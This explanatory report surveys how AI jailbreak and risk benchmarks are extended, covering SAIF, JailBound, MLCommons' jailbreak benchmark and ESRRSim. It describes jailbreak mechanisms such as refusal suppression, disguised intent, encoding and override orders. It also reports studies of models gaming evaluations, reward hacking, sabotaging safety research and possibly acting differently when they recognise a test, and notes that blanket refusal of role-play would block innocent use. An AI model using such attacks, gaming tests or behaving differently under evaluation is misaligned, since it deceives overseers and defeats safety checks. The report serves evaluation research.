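# Keeping generative AI risk evaluations current: new jailbreaks, new prompt types and unforeseen risks

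## What a risk evaluation pipeline is and what extending it means

A risk evaluation for generative AI is a test in which people or programs send a system requests that could lead to harm and then judge its responses. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside bodies run them to compare products. Most of the systems tested are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which developers train to refuse certain requests. A model that refuses a plain request will sometimes answer the same request when it is phrased or presented differently, and researchers have steadily published new ways to do this since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. A test from one year can therefore miss what users try in the next, and several research groups now design evaluations that can incorporate new material without being rebuilt.

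### One evaluation, step by step

A harmless example can show how a risk evaluation pipeline works. Suppose a library runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels with readers, and the library has instructed it never to give away an ending. Spoilers stand in for the risks in a real evaluation, such as violent crime or privacy violations.

The testers start by choosing a hazard, a category of harm that an answer could cause or assist. The library has one hazard, spoilers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven, including violent crimes, defamation and hate. (MLCommons is an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.) An ordered list of hazards is called a taxonomy.

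The seed prompt comes next. It is the plain harmful request before anyone disguises it. For the library, it is a direct question about who committed the murder in a given novel, so ten novels give ten seeds. Maple and colleagues use 24 seeds per hazard, 264 in all. They first tried candidate seeds on several systems, and then people reviewed whether each was suitable for rewriting.

Then the testers apply a jailbreak, a way of rewriting a request so that a system gives an answer it would normally refuse. Prompt type is a broader term for the general form of a request, such as role-play, step-by-step reasoning or expert instruction, whether or not the person means to deceive. A reader who asks the chatbot to speak as the novel's detective is using role-play. The same role-play becomes a jailbreak when the reader uses it to try to make the chatbot reveal the murderer's name despite the rule.

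Hazards and jailbreaks vary independently. In Maple and colleagues' terms, the hazard is the harmful outcome and the attack is the mechanism, so one mechanism can be used for every hazard. Test sets therefore grow by multiplication. Four jailbreaks applied to the library's ten seeds make forty attack prompts. *JailMeter* (2026), a real evaluation framework for jailbreaks, combines 60 harmful questions with 11 methods into 660 test prompts.

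The testers send all forty prompts to the system under test and store the answers. They also send the ten seeds without any rewriting, as a baseline for checking whether the jailbreaks changed anything. Without it, a chatbot that reveals endings to anyone who asks would seem to do so because of the jailbreaks.

A judge now reads each answer and decides whether it is harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. Any judge needs a written standard to decide, for example, whether a hint to "look again at the gardener" counts as a spoiler. Real standards have to cover hundreds of such cases. Under the MLCommons standard, the judge scores an answer on whether it legitimizes the harm and whether it enables it. Judges also make mistakes, and MLCommons has measured some of them.

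The last step is to calculate the attack success rate, which is the number of harmful answers to attack prompts divided by the number of attack prompts. If the judge finds spoilers in 12 of the 40 answers, the rate is 30%. If one of the ten plain questions also produced a spoiler, the baseline is 10%, so the jailbreaks added 20 percentage points.

That number depends on how the test was set up, so rates from different papers may not be comparable. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project that turns published attacks into runnable tests, gives the example of two attacks with published success rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. Comparing them means very little because the two papers used different sets of harmful requests, different versions of GPT-4 as the target and different testing protocols. The rate also isn't the probability of harm in ordinary use, which also depends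 on how often users make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which sexual content had a prevalence of 5.93% and self-harm 0.05%. If the failure rate were the same in both categories, users would meet failures involving sexual content more than a hundred times as often as failures involving self-harm.

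### Fixed questions or fresh ones

The library could keep its forty prompts and put them to every chatbot it considers buying. That would be a static benchmark, a set of test prompts that stays the same for every system until the benchmark's owners issue a new version. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 89% use fixed data. Fixed prompts make chatbots easier to compare. When two chatbots answer the same forty prompts and the same judge reads the answers, a difference in score has few explanations besides a difference between the chatbots, although with only forty prompts it could also be due to chance.

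A static benchmark becomes outdated in two ways. New attacks appear that it doesn't include, and its old prompts become less reliable as tests because developers train models on ever larger parts of the internet, which may include those prompts. Maple and colleagues keep their attack set secret partly to stop developers from fitting their systems to it. Secrecy keeps the existing prompts useful for longer, but it doesn't help the benchmark cover new attacks.

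In dynamic evaluation, a program or a person generates or adapts the prompts during the test. For the library, this might be a second language model that reads each refusal and rewords the question. Such a test can find weaknesses that no stored prompt would have reached, and a developer can't memorize it in advance. However, two chatbots no longer face the same questions, so one may score worse because it is weaker or because the program found a good line of attack early in the session. Testers can make scores more comparable by holding the seeds, the judge and the number of attempts constant, but the scores still depend on the attacking program's skill as well as the chatbot's. If the library upgrades that program next spring, last year's scores will no longer be directly comparable with new ones.

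The usual compromise between comparable results and a current test is to release numbered versions. All models are evaluated on the same version until a new one replaces it. How well this works depends on how many new jailbreaks, prompt types and risks appear between versions.

### How many jailbreaks there are

To show the pace of jailbreak research, the conference slides of Fang and colleagues cite 258 jailbreak papers in a dataset covering 2022 to 2024 and more than 200 catalogued attacks. The first figure comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks* by Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), who collected 12 papers introducing jailbreak benchmarks and 246 other jailbreak papers from the 23 months after ChatGPT's launch, or about eleven a month. This is not a full count, because they took the 246 from four curated reading lists on GitHub, which favour work that people have already noticed. The slides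 credit the second figure to *JailbreakRadar* (2024), but its taxonomy covers only 17 techniques in six categories, so the figure of 200 is at best a loose indication.

A newer survey, *SoK* by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 271 candidate studies or methods on the attack side. It kept 116 distinct jailbreak attacks after removing duplicates and work outside its scope. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label that security researchers give to surveys, so several papers share it.) The lower figure is not evidence that the pace has dropped, because 258 is a count of papers, 116 is a count of attacks left after screening, and the two searches followed different rules. The total can also vary greatly with the unit counted. An earlier survey with the same label, *SoK* (2025), assembled 445,752 individual jailbreak prompts from 48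 sources.

These figures don't give a clear growth rate, but they do show that benchmarks test fewer attacks than have been published. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark with 19 attack methods, lists 12, 18 and 19 methods for three well-known earlier frameworks, and Maple and colleagues implement 12. Some of this gap is harmless, because many published attacks are variants of each other and MLCommons aims to cover each category in its taxonomy rather than every variant. But when a new attack falls outside the existing categories, a benchmark with a fixed attack set contains nothing similar until its next version.

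### Three kinds of extension

Designers often describe an evaluation as extensible, meaning that it can take in something new without being rebuilt. The term is vague unless the new thing is specified. The three kinds of extension below are this report's own classification, based on which part of the pipeline has to change.

The smallest kind of extension adds an item to an existing part of the pipeline. If the library learns of a fifth jailbreak and applies it to the ten seeds, it has fifty attack prompts instead of forty. The chatbot, the judge and the definition of a spoiler stay the same. A new prompt type or seed can be added in the same way. For a new attack, somebody still has to read the paper describing it, write code that fits the framework, and check that the result behaves as the paper reported. According to Fang and colleagues, engineers usually do this by hand, and a new attack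 reaches the test frameworks weeks or months after publication. Their design puts the datasets, the execution of attacks and the judging behind separate interfaces, so that engineers can add to one without changing the other two.

Some attacks, however, don't fit the slot because they can't be stored as prompts. *JailMeter* points to methods that change the settings by which a model picks its next word, or that force certain words into set positions in the answer. An attack may also fit the slot but produce answers that the judge can't evaluate properly. MLCommons implemented twelve attacks but reports results for eleven, because a limitation of its evaluator made the answers to the twelfth unusable for the statistics. So even this lightest kind of extension can require work on another part of the pipeline.

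A second kind changes the interface, the channel through which the system receives requests and acts on them. Suppose a reader can now ask about the ending over several messages, each harmless by itself, or upload a photograph of the last page. Or suppose the library gives the chatbot access to book reviews and lets it draft the monthly newsletter. If the chatbot names the murderer in the newsletter and then declines to do so when a reader asks, a judge that sees only the reply will mark it safe.

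Mia and colleagues observed the serious version of this in agents, systems that plan, remember and use tools over many steps. Filters could keep the final answer clean while the planning, memory or tool use remained unsafe. Their experiments used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the size of the effect in the largest systems is unknown. But the blind spot would exist at any size, because the judge checks only the final answer. Attacks can also reach agents by more routes, through retrieved documents, stored memories, tool outputs and messages from other agents as well as the user's own message.

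Extending an evaluation to such systems means building simulated tools for the agent to use, recording every step, deciding how many turns an attacker gets, and writing criteria for judging the agent's actions as well as its text. This is closer to building a new test than to adding cases to an existing one. Most existing tests don't yet do this. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 68% of the benchmarks rely on isolated single exchanges, and the current version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark excludes multi-turn conversations, images and tool use. Yet *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, counts 45 core methods.

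The remaining kind of extension changes the standard of harm. Suppose the library decides that its chatbot should also never put a reader off a book. The existing jailbreaks carry over, since attacks and hazards vary independently, and somebody can write ten new seeds in an afternoon. But the judge has learned to look for murderers' names, so it will pass responses that sneer at a reader's taste. The library has to define the new harm, decide where honest criticism ends, collect examples labelled by people, and check the judge's verdicts against those labels.

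A trial benchmark that Yu and colleagues built for conversations with American teenagers about mental health shows how much work it takes to do this properly. They based severity on an existing clinical instrument with four action levels, and used expert judgment to turn those levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They rated the quality of the answers on a scale that psychologists use to rate therapists. Their automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, though so small a sample gives only a rough estimate. The disagreements arose mainly where the expert inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording, which a judge in this area should be able to catch. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels used.

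### Known, unknown and untested

All three kinds of extension require that someone has noticed what is missing. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by whether we are aware of them and whether we understand them. This gives a matrix of four cells, often called the Rumsfeld matrix after the American defence secretary who made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous. Yu and colleagues assigned each of their 210 benchmarks to one cell of this matrix.

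| Cell | Aware of it? | Understand it? | An AI example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | A chatbot produces toxic language in reply to prompts that researchers have already documented | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | A jailbreak that nobody has found yet, in a category of failure that testers expect | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | A model becomes unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, which robustness researchers know well and safety tests rarely cover | 5 |
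| Unknown unknowns | No | No | Harmful group behaviour that emerges when several AI agents interact, before anyone has observed it | 2 |

The counts come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat them as trends. The difference between 170 and 2 is large enough to make the trend clear.

The third row, for risks that are understood but that people are not aware of, is probably the most useful of the four. Yu and colleagues use it for risks that researchers in other fields have documented but that safety tests overlook. Their examples are unfamiliar inputs and the unequal harm that systems do to vulnerable groups, which ethics research has long studied but safety benchmarks rarely cover. Because the research already exists, someone can close the gap by reading it, writing the hazard down and building a judge for it.

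Risks also move between cells. In one of the two benchmarks in the last row, Perez and colleagues had a language model write test questions in bulk and came upon sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy no longer belongs in that row. For an evaluation that omits it now, it is at best an unknown known.

An unforeseen risk, meaning a harm or failure that an evaluation's designers did not list when they built it, can therefore come from either of the last two rows. New jailbreaks mostly belong to the first two. A fifth jailbreak in the library's test may expose a spoiler that the other four missed, but the judge still checks only for spoilers, so a chatbot that has begun to insult its readers will pass. SAIF, a framework for testing generative AI in the public sector, deserves a close look for this reason, because its designers say that making room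 for new jailbreaks and prompt types also lets it respond to unforeseen risks.

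## How SAIF combines risks, scenarios, jailbreaks and prompt types

*SAIF* (Lee, Kim and Whang, 2025), short for "Systematic dAta generatIon Framework", describes a method for writing test prompts for AI systems that governments use. The three researchers, from KAIST in South Korea, found few test sets written for public services, where a wrong answer can do real damage. For example, a welfare chatbot that misstates the rules may lead people to miss benefits they are entitled to. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how many failures the method finds, or in which systems.

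### From a risk to a prompt

Testers begin by breaking broad risks into narrower subtopics. Lee and colleagues start from a taxonomy that other researchers compiled from 8 government policies and 16 company guidelines. They sort the risks under four headings: system and operational misuse, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Each subtopic is a hazard, such as identity theft, hateful content, surveillance or defamation, and their table of examples has 37 subtopics under the four headings.

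Some of the 37 risks overlap. Misleading content is listed under content safety and false information under legal risks, though most people would struggle to say how they differ. Public opinion manipulation, political manipulation and propaganda also overlap heavily, and "harmful content" could cover most of the other risks.

For each subtopic, the testers then design scenarios, or situations where the harm could arise. These depend mainly on the modality, or medium, of the system's output, such as text, images or video. For example, the system might write hate speech in a text scenario or draw an offensive picture in an image scenario.

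Next, the testers apply a jailbreak. Lee and colleagues name three methods. Refusal suppression adds an instruction meant to stop the model from declining. Disguised intent makes a harmful request look like a joke or an innocent question. A hypothetical scenario places the request inside an imagined situation. Like MLCommons, SAIF keeps the attack method separate from the hazard.

The last stage puts the jailbroken request into different prompt types. The paper names six. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step, and zero-shot chain-of-thought does the same without worked examples. Role-playing assigns the model a role, and expert prompting gives it specialist knowledge. Rails are rules that restrict what the output may contain. Reflection has the model criticise and revise its own answer.

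Most of these six techniques come from research on getting better work out of models, and an office worker might use any of them with no bad intent. That is a good reason to give them a separate stage, but the two stages overlap in places. A hypothetical scenario in role-play form is one fiction inside another, and if the model complies, it is hard to tell which one caused it to.

### What the raters decide

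In SAIF, human raters score each output on a Likert scale, a set of ordered options such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for how strongly it shows the risk the prompt targeted. One advantage of human raters in an extensible design is that they can assess text, pictures and video. They can also be easier to adapt when a tester adds a subtopic, because they need new instructions, whereas an automated classifier may need new training data.

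Lee and colleagues don't specify how many points the scale has, how many people rate each answer or what happens when raters disagree, all of which affect the results. Calculating an attack success rate requires classing each answer as a failure or not, so somebody has to decide which scores count as failures. Two agencies could give the same chatbot identical ratings but report different rates if only one counts a middling score as a failure.

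Rating answers one at a time also works poorly for some of the 37 subtopics. One is unintentional discrimination, for which Lee and colleagues give the example of an immigration screening system whose decisions reflect applicants' race or origin. A rater who sees a single rejected application usually can't tell whether either played a part. To find out, testers would have to submit many applications that differ only in the applicant's background and compare the decisions. They wouldn't need a jailbreak, because the harm arises when officials use the system normally.

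### How the prompts multiply

Lee and colleagues don't give a total number of prompts, but the lists in their paper are enough for an illustration. If testers wrote one prompt for every combination of 37 subtopics, three modalities, three jailbreak methods and six prompt types, they would write 37 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 1,998 prompts. We can also assume that three people rate each answer and that each rating takes two minutes, though rating a video would probably take longer.

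| What the testers add | New prompts | New ratings | Hours of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the starting set) | 1,998 | 5,994 | 200 |
| One jailbreak method | 666 | 1,998 | 67 |
| One modality | 666 | 1,998 | 67 |
| One prompt type | 333 | 999 | 33 |
| One subtopic | 54 | 162 | 5 |

One person needs about five working weeks to rate the starting set for one system, so an agency choosing between four chatbots needs about twenty weeks of one person's work. The agency also has to redo the ratings when a supplier replaces the underlying model, because the old answers came from a system the public no longer uses.

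Each extension makes the next one more work. Adding a fourth jailbreak, for example, raises the number of prompts needed for a new subtopic from 54 to 72. Testing all 116 distinct attacks that Mia and colleagues counted in their survey would take 77,256 prompts and more than 7,700 hours of rating, or nearly four years of work for one person. The design can include every new jailbreak, but an agency with a normal budget can't test them all.

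The table leaves out the work of writing the prompts and the rating instructions. This matters most for a new subtopic, in the bottom row. It takes the fewest resources to run, but it is the only addition in the table that gives raters a new harm to look for, and someone has to define that harm before anyone can rate it.

Lee and colleagues recommend concentrating on essential prompt types and specific risks. They worry more about what agencies do with the results than about rating time. Training a model too hard against jailbreaks may make it respond slowly or refuse too much, and privacy law may limit what a public body can do. Their advice would also shrink the test, but testers who keep only the combinations that already look important drop the ones most likely to surprise them.

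A random sample would lose less. If the testers drew 200 of the 1,998 prompts at random, a weakness that appears in only one combination would have about a 10% chance of being in the sample. But if one pairing of jailbreak and prompt type defeated a system's image safeguards for all 37 subtopics, the sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of those prompts. Sampling preserves most of the test's ability to find broad weaknesses with a tenth of the rating work.

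### Can new jailbreaks prepare a test for unforeseen risks?

In their abstract, Lee and colleagues say that SAIF accommodates new jailbreak methods and prompt types, "thereby enabling effective responses to unforeseen risk scenarios". This inference is hard to defend, because each jailbreak that testers add gives them 666 new prompts, all on subtopics already on the list.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, isn't among the 37 subtopics, although a public service that talks to lonely or distressed people could plausibly cause it. Testers could add jailbreaks for years without producing a prompt about it or asking a rater to look for it. It would enter the test only when somebody thought of it and added it in the stage that breaks down risks.

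In SAIF, a "scenario" is a situation in which a listed harm arises, so "unforeseen risk scenarios" might mean new situations rather than new harms. Even this narrower claim doesn't follow from the design, because a person writes the scenarios, and adding a jailbreak or a prompt type doesn't create new ones.

A better argument for the claim, which Lee and colleagues don't make in any detail, is that systems can fail on combinations even when they handle each part safely. In the illustration above, testing the three jailbreaks and the six prompt types separately would take 999 prompts. The full set takes twice as many, but it can reveal failures that nobody predicted, such as disguised intent becoming much more effective in a prompt that asks for reflection. To attribute such a failure to the pairing, the testers would also need versions with no jailbreak or no special prompt type, which would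 bring the total to 3,108.

Such a discovery would be a new route to a harm on the list, so it is a known unknown in the matrix that Wisakanto and colleagues use. It would still be valuable, and unforeseen in the ordinary sense.

Human raters could also help catch unforeseen risks. Suppose a prompt aimed at copyright infringement leads a chatbot to reveal a claimant's address. An attentive rater would notice, but the form covers only copyright, so the correct rating is low and the system passes. A box on the form for anything else that looks wrong would catch some of these cases with almost no extra work. SAIF as published doesn't include such a box, which would be more relevant to unforeseen risks than the slot for new jailbreaks is.

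To find more subtopics, Lee and colleagues plan to search for risks related to those already listed, using knowledge graphs (networks of concepts joined by their relationships). This could help with the unknown knowns, but the paper gives no results for it.

### JailBound: a model that writes the combinations

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar idea into practice, but uses a language model for the writing that SAIF leaves to people. Each test combines one of 12 risk categories, one of ten application domains and one of nine attack types. The domains include healthcare, finance and education, as well as legal and government services, which is SAIF's whole field.

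To build the generator, Wu and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from public datasets and had a large model label about 100,000 training examples by category, domain and attack type. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on these examples, training it further for this one task. A tester gives the generator a category, a domain and an attack type, with their definitions, and a plain harmful request. The generator returns an attack prompt that fits all three.

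The lists allow 12 × 10 × 9 = 1,080 combinations. Wu and colleagues tested the 169 they considered valid, or about 16%. Presumably many of the others make little sense, as would many of SAIF's 1,998 combinations. The 169 combinations have 26,554 prompts, an average of 157 each, but most of the experiments use only one prompt per combination, so the typical result is based on 169 prompts.

Wu and colleagues tested the generated prompts and five older benchmarks on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The generated prompts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 15.5% for HarmBench, an established jailbreak benchmark, and 0.9% to 7.0% for the other four. The generated prompts were therefore about as effective as the best older set, and their main advantage was breadth. A separate automated search, which adapts prompts to a particular model, raised JailBound's success rate to 71.6% and HarmBench's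 to 56.4%.

Covering many risk categories mattered when Wu and colleagues compared two versions of OpenChat, an open-source chat model. After the search had adapted the prompts to each version, the attacks succeeded 67.6% of the time on OpenChat-3.5 and 24.6% on one release of OpenChat-3.6. But at least one attack succeeded in 85.4% of risk categories on the newer version, compared with 39.4% on the older one. A test restricted to a few hazards could have missed most of the newer model's weak spots.

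The experiments also give some support to the argument about combinations. One of the nine attack types mixes several tactics that each look harmless alone. Before the search, this type succeeded 42.9% of the time, and none of the other six types in the published breakdown exceeded 31.6%. One would expect this result if combinations expose weaknesses that single tactics miss, but the evidence is thin because the 169 prompts average about 19 per type and Wu and colleagues give no error bars. They also cite earlier work in which safety training carried over poorly between prompt variations, which is another reason to vary the form of a request.

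The attacks also work on models other than the one Wu and colleagues developed them on. They used the search to adapt prompts to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then sent those prompts to 45 other models. Across all 46, average success rates ranged from 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 67.7% on OpenChat-3.6. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial systems were among the most resistant, possibly because these companies filter requests and answers as well as training the model. The experiments can't separate the effect of filtering from that of training.

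Wu and colleagues describe the framework as extensible to new risk categories, domains and attack types. They report that the whole process took about 70 hours of compute time, 64 of which went on labelling the training examples. Judging the answers to 169 prompts took 13 minutes on one graphics processor, while three human raters would need 17 hours in total under the assumptions in the SAIF illustration. Adding a thirteenth risk category would take very little time if the generator can work from its definition alone, but longer if it needs new labelled examples and more training. The reported experiments draw on the 12 categories that the generator learned in training, so they don't show whether a definition is enough.

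The judge is a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues use a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe from the answer alone, without the request or the risk category. The second judge they used as a check works the same way. A tester who adds a new risk category therefore changes the prompts, but the judge still scores answers by the criteria it learned before.

JailBound includes emotional dependence in a category for harms that arise from interaction between people and chatbots. But a judge without information about who asked or why can rate as harmless a warm reply that encourages someone to rely on the chatbot. A low success rate in this category might therefore mean that the model gave safe replies or that the judge couldn't detect the harm.

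JailBound also covers only single text exchanges. It leaves multi-turn conversations, agents and images to future work, so SAIF's stated scope is broader in this respect.

### A taxonomy that also supplies criteria for the judge

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, April 2026) deals with the judging problem more directly. It presents ESRRSim, a framework developed by responsible AI researchers at Amazon to test whether models pursue their own objectives against the user's intentions. In reward hacking, for example, a model scores well on a task without achieving the task's purpose. In evaluation gaming, it changes its performance in a test to influence its developers' decisions. These are two of the taxonomy's seven categories, which are divided into 20 subcategories.

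Kumarage and colleagues designed the taxonomy so that anyone can register a new category under an identification number without changing the rest of the pipeline. Four programs, each built on a language model, then prepare the tests. The first writes a realistic workplace scenario in which the behaviour might appear. The second checks the scenario's quality and rejects it if it is too similar to earlier ones. The third turns the scenario into a prompt that doesn't reveal it is a test. The fourth writes two checklists for that prompt, one with 10 to 15 criteria for the visible answer and one with 8 to 12 for the model's written reasoning.

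SAIF and JailBound lack these checklists. Each new category comes with its own criteria, which the judge receives along with each new prompt. Each criterion has a weight, from 0.7 for an ambiguous sign to 1.0 for direct evidence. A scenario's score is the total weight of the criteria the model triggered divided by the total weight of all the criteria, and a score above 0.3 counts as a detection.

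Under this rule, a model has to trigger four criteria on a checklist of 12 equally weighted ones before the scenario counts, so a single outright lie could go unrecorded. Kumarage and colleagues therefore also report how often a model triggered at least one criterion. The model with the lowest detection rate, glm-5 (14.45%), did so in 25.76% of scenarios.

Adding a category leaves the later stages unchanged but requires a fair amount of manual work in the earlier ones. A person has to define the category, describe the behaviour that would reveal it, choose which of six scenario types could bring it out, and explain why. The current taxonomy has 25 pairings of category and scenario type, and Kumarage and colleagues wrote two or three example templates by hand for each. At that rate, a new category would need three or four pairings and roughly 7 to 11 templates. Generating the scenarios is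 quick by comparison. The full set of 1,052 took about nine hours on eight graphics processors, or a little over an hour per category.

Quality checks suggest that the automatic part needs supervision. Three language models rated how effectively the scenarios created an opportunity for the risky behaviour and gave them an average of 2.92 out of 3. Human experts who checked a sample of 70 gave an average of 2.34. The experts also rated the checklists for visible answers lower, with an average of 3.81 out of 5 against 4.69 from the models. One of the three models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, had written the scenarios it was rating.

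Kumarage and colleagues ran the test on 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used a single language model as the judge. Detection rates on the seven original categories ranged from 14.45% for glm-5 to 72.72% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. They describe how to add a category but report no trial of adding an eighth and measuring how well the new tests worked.

Kumarage and colleagues built the taxonomy from reports of behaviour that other researchers had already observed or predicted, so the framework covers harms that SAIF's list leaves out, such as a model sabotaging research into its own safety. They say the taxonomy isn't exhaustive and ask others to add to it.

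The results from Kumarage and colleagues also suggest that models may recognise when they are being tested, a problem that new categories can't solve. The detection rate fell from 70.53% for glm-4.7 to 14.45% for its successor, glm-5. They say their data fit both the explanation that glm-5 behaves better and the explanation that it is better at recognising a test. Scenarios that probe whether a model notices it is under evaluation had the lowest average detection rate of the six types, at 28.94%. They read this as a sign that models adjust their behaviour when they suspect a test. If glm-5 has learned to spot this style of scenario, generating more of them would probably give the same low rate for the same reason.

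## How MLCommons updates its jailbreak benchmark

The papers on SAIF, JailBound and ESRRSim explain how to add new material, but none reports an update. MLCommons has updated its jailbreak benchmark twice in a year. Version 0.5, published in October 2025, was a draft. Version 0.7, published in February 2026, gave a method for choosing attacks but no test results. Version 1.0, published in October 2026, was the first full run. These updates show that adding new attacks means changing much of the rest of the benchmark too.

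### The Resilience Gap

The benchmark relies on a measure that Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced with version 0.5. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe answers to the seed prompts minus the share of safe answers to the attack prompts:

Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate on seeds − safe-answer rate under attack

In the library's test, safe answers fell from 90% to 70%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A negative gap means a system gave safer answers under attack than when it wasn't attacked.

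A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. If one chatbot's share of safe answers falls from 95% to 75% and another's falls from 70% to 65%, the second has a smaller gap but gives more unsafe answers in both conditions. MLCommons therefore reports the gap and also grades each system on both conditions.

For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues tested 39 text systems on 1,200 seed prompts covering twelve hazards, then repeated the test with jailbroken versions of the same prompts. The share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and 35 of the 39 systems received a lower grade under attack. The panel contained only open-weight models, and the team skipped any that failed to run, so MLCommons' launch announcement, *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, somewhat overstated the result's scope by calling it "industry-wide".

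The jailbreaks differed greatly in strength. All but one cut at least one system's safe-answer rate by more than 30 points, yet the weakest had almost no effect overall. Because every jailbreak counts equally in the score, adding weak ones makes a system look more resistant. Suppose ten jailbreaks each lower a system's safe-answer rate by 20 points, and the testers add ten more that do nothing. The average drop halves to 10 points, although the system hasn't changed. A benchmark that keeps adding attacks therefore needs a rule for choosing them, and version 0.5 had only loose descriptive groups.

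### Sorting attacks by mechanism

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) supplied such a rule with version 0.7, in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. Their taxonomy sorts jailbreaks by mechanism, meaning the way a prompt gets past a system's safeguards. It is a tree of four families, which divide into eight categories and then into seventeen leaves, the narrowest groups.

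Perturbation attacks change the wording or spelling of a request but keep its meaning. Encoding attacks hide the request in another notation or format. Overt carriers, such as role-play or a direct order to ignore the rules, work openly in ordinary language. Composition and ordering attacks depend on how a prompt's parts are arranged, as when harmless material surrounds a harmful request.

Each attack belongs to exactly one leaf of the tree, based on its dominant mechanism. Without this rule, two laboratories could put the same prompt in different categories and report different success rates for role-play attacks, even if the model's answers were identical. The tree is designed so that researchers can add a leaf for a new mechanism without relabeling older attacks or changing earlier results.

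Because of the one-leaf rule, Maple and colleagues exclude prompts that combine several techniques when none clearly dominates, and leave them for a later version. This is a serious omission, because mixed tactics had the highest published success rate of any attack type in the JailBound experiments before the automated search.

MLCommons describes the taxonomy as extensible, meaning that new attacks and new mechanisms can be added. This doesn't include new hazards, and covering images or conversations would need further work. Version 1.0 uses the same tree as version 0.7, so the releases haven't yet added a leaf for a new mechanism.

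### From a published attack to a scored one

A new attack goes through several steps before it affects a system's score, starting with selection. For version 0.7, Maple and colleagues searched academic databases and curated lists for attacks published between 2015 and 2025, using fixed rules for what to include. An attack that quickly becomes prominent can bypass this search if reputable media cover it widely, practitioners take it up rapidly, or an outside body wants to use it in a benchmark or standard. The working group can then admit it directly. This fast track keeps the benchmark from missing widely discussed attacks, but it also favours famous ones, a bias that the systematic search should reduce.

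Next, the group assigns the attack to a leaf and a tier. Tier 1 attacks count towards the published results, while Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later expansion.

Engineers then choose the attack's settings, since many published attacks come in several variants. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues tried a range of them on about 15 spare seeds and three models. People and language models judged the answers, and the team kept the variants with the highest success rates. The benchmark therefore uses each attack in roughly its strongest documented form, at least against those three models. Two of the three, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small, and a variant that works well on them may work badly on a much larger system.

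Qwen2.5-7B was used to help write one of the attacks and was also among the systems tested. The benchmark's rules forbid this overlap because attacks tuned on a system put it at an unfair disadvantage. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after the run. They calculated that removing that attack wouldn't change the model's grade.

In the last step, validation, the engineers discard prompts whose rewriting is broken or incomplete and replace them with prompts from another attack in the same category. They sometimes can't reproduce the success rates in the original papers, which may have used a different definition of success or older models. Fang and colleagues have automated much of the work of turning a paper into a runnable attack, but somebody still has to decide whether the result belongs in the benchmark.

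Each attack belongs to one leaf, so the twelve attacks in version 1.0 cover at most twelve of the seventeen leaves. MLCommons aimed to include at least one attack from each of the eight categories, but it left one attack unscored, the only one in Content Framing and Deception. The published scores therefore cover at most seven categories and eleven leaves.

### What version 1.0 found

Maple and colleagues chose the open-weight chat models with the most monthly downloads, taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. The classes were divided at about 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count roughly indicates its size. They selected ten models but lost two when the hosting service changed its catalogue, leaving three smaller models and five larger ones. The test excludes closed commercial systems, partly because their terms of service may forbid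 this kind of testing.

Each system answered the 264 seeds and the attack prompts built from them. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the seeds to 18.65% on the attack prompts, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The mean gap differed greatly between the size classes. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the overall average implies a mean slightly below zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps.

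Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps, but their data can't distinguish between them. A system may give a harmless answer because it doesn't understand a disguised request. The judge may mark a disguised answer safe because it doesn't understand the answer. Or the system may recognise the jailbreak and refuse it.

Even the last explanation is only partly good news. If the library's chatbot refused all role-play, it would do very well on this test, but readers couldn't have an innocent conversation with a novel's detective. Maple and colleagues are considering separate tests for refusals triggered by the style of a jailbreak and those triggered by the harmful request inside it.

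Jailbreaks increased unsafe answers most on the hazards where systems had refused most reliably. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% on violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% on indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% on sexual content. Maple and colleagues suggest that hazards with the most refusals leave the most for a jailbreak to bypass. However, the baseline rates come from only 192 answers per hazard without jailbreaks (24 seeds on each of eight systems), so 1.56% is three unsafe answers.

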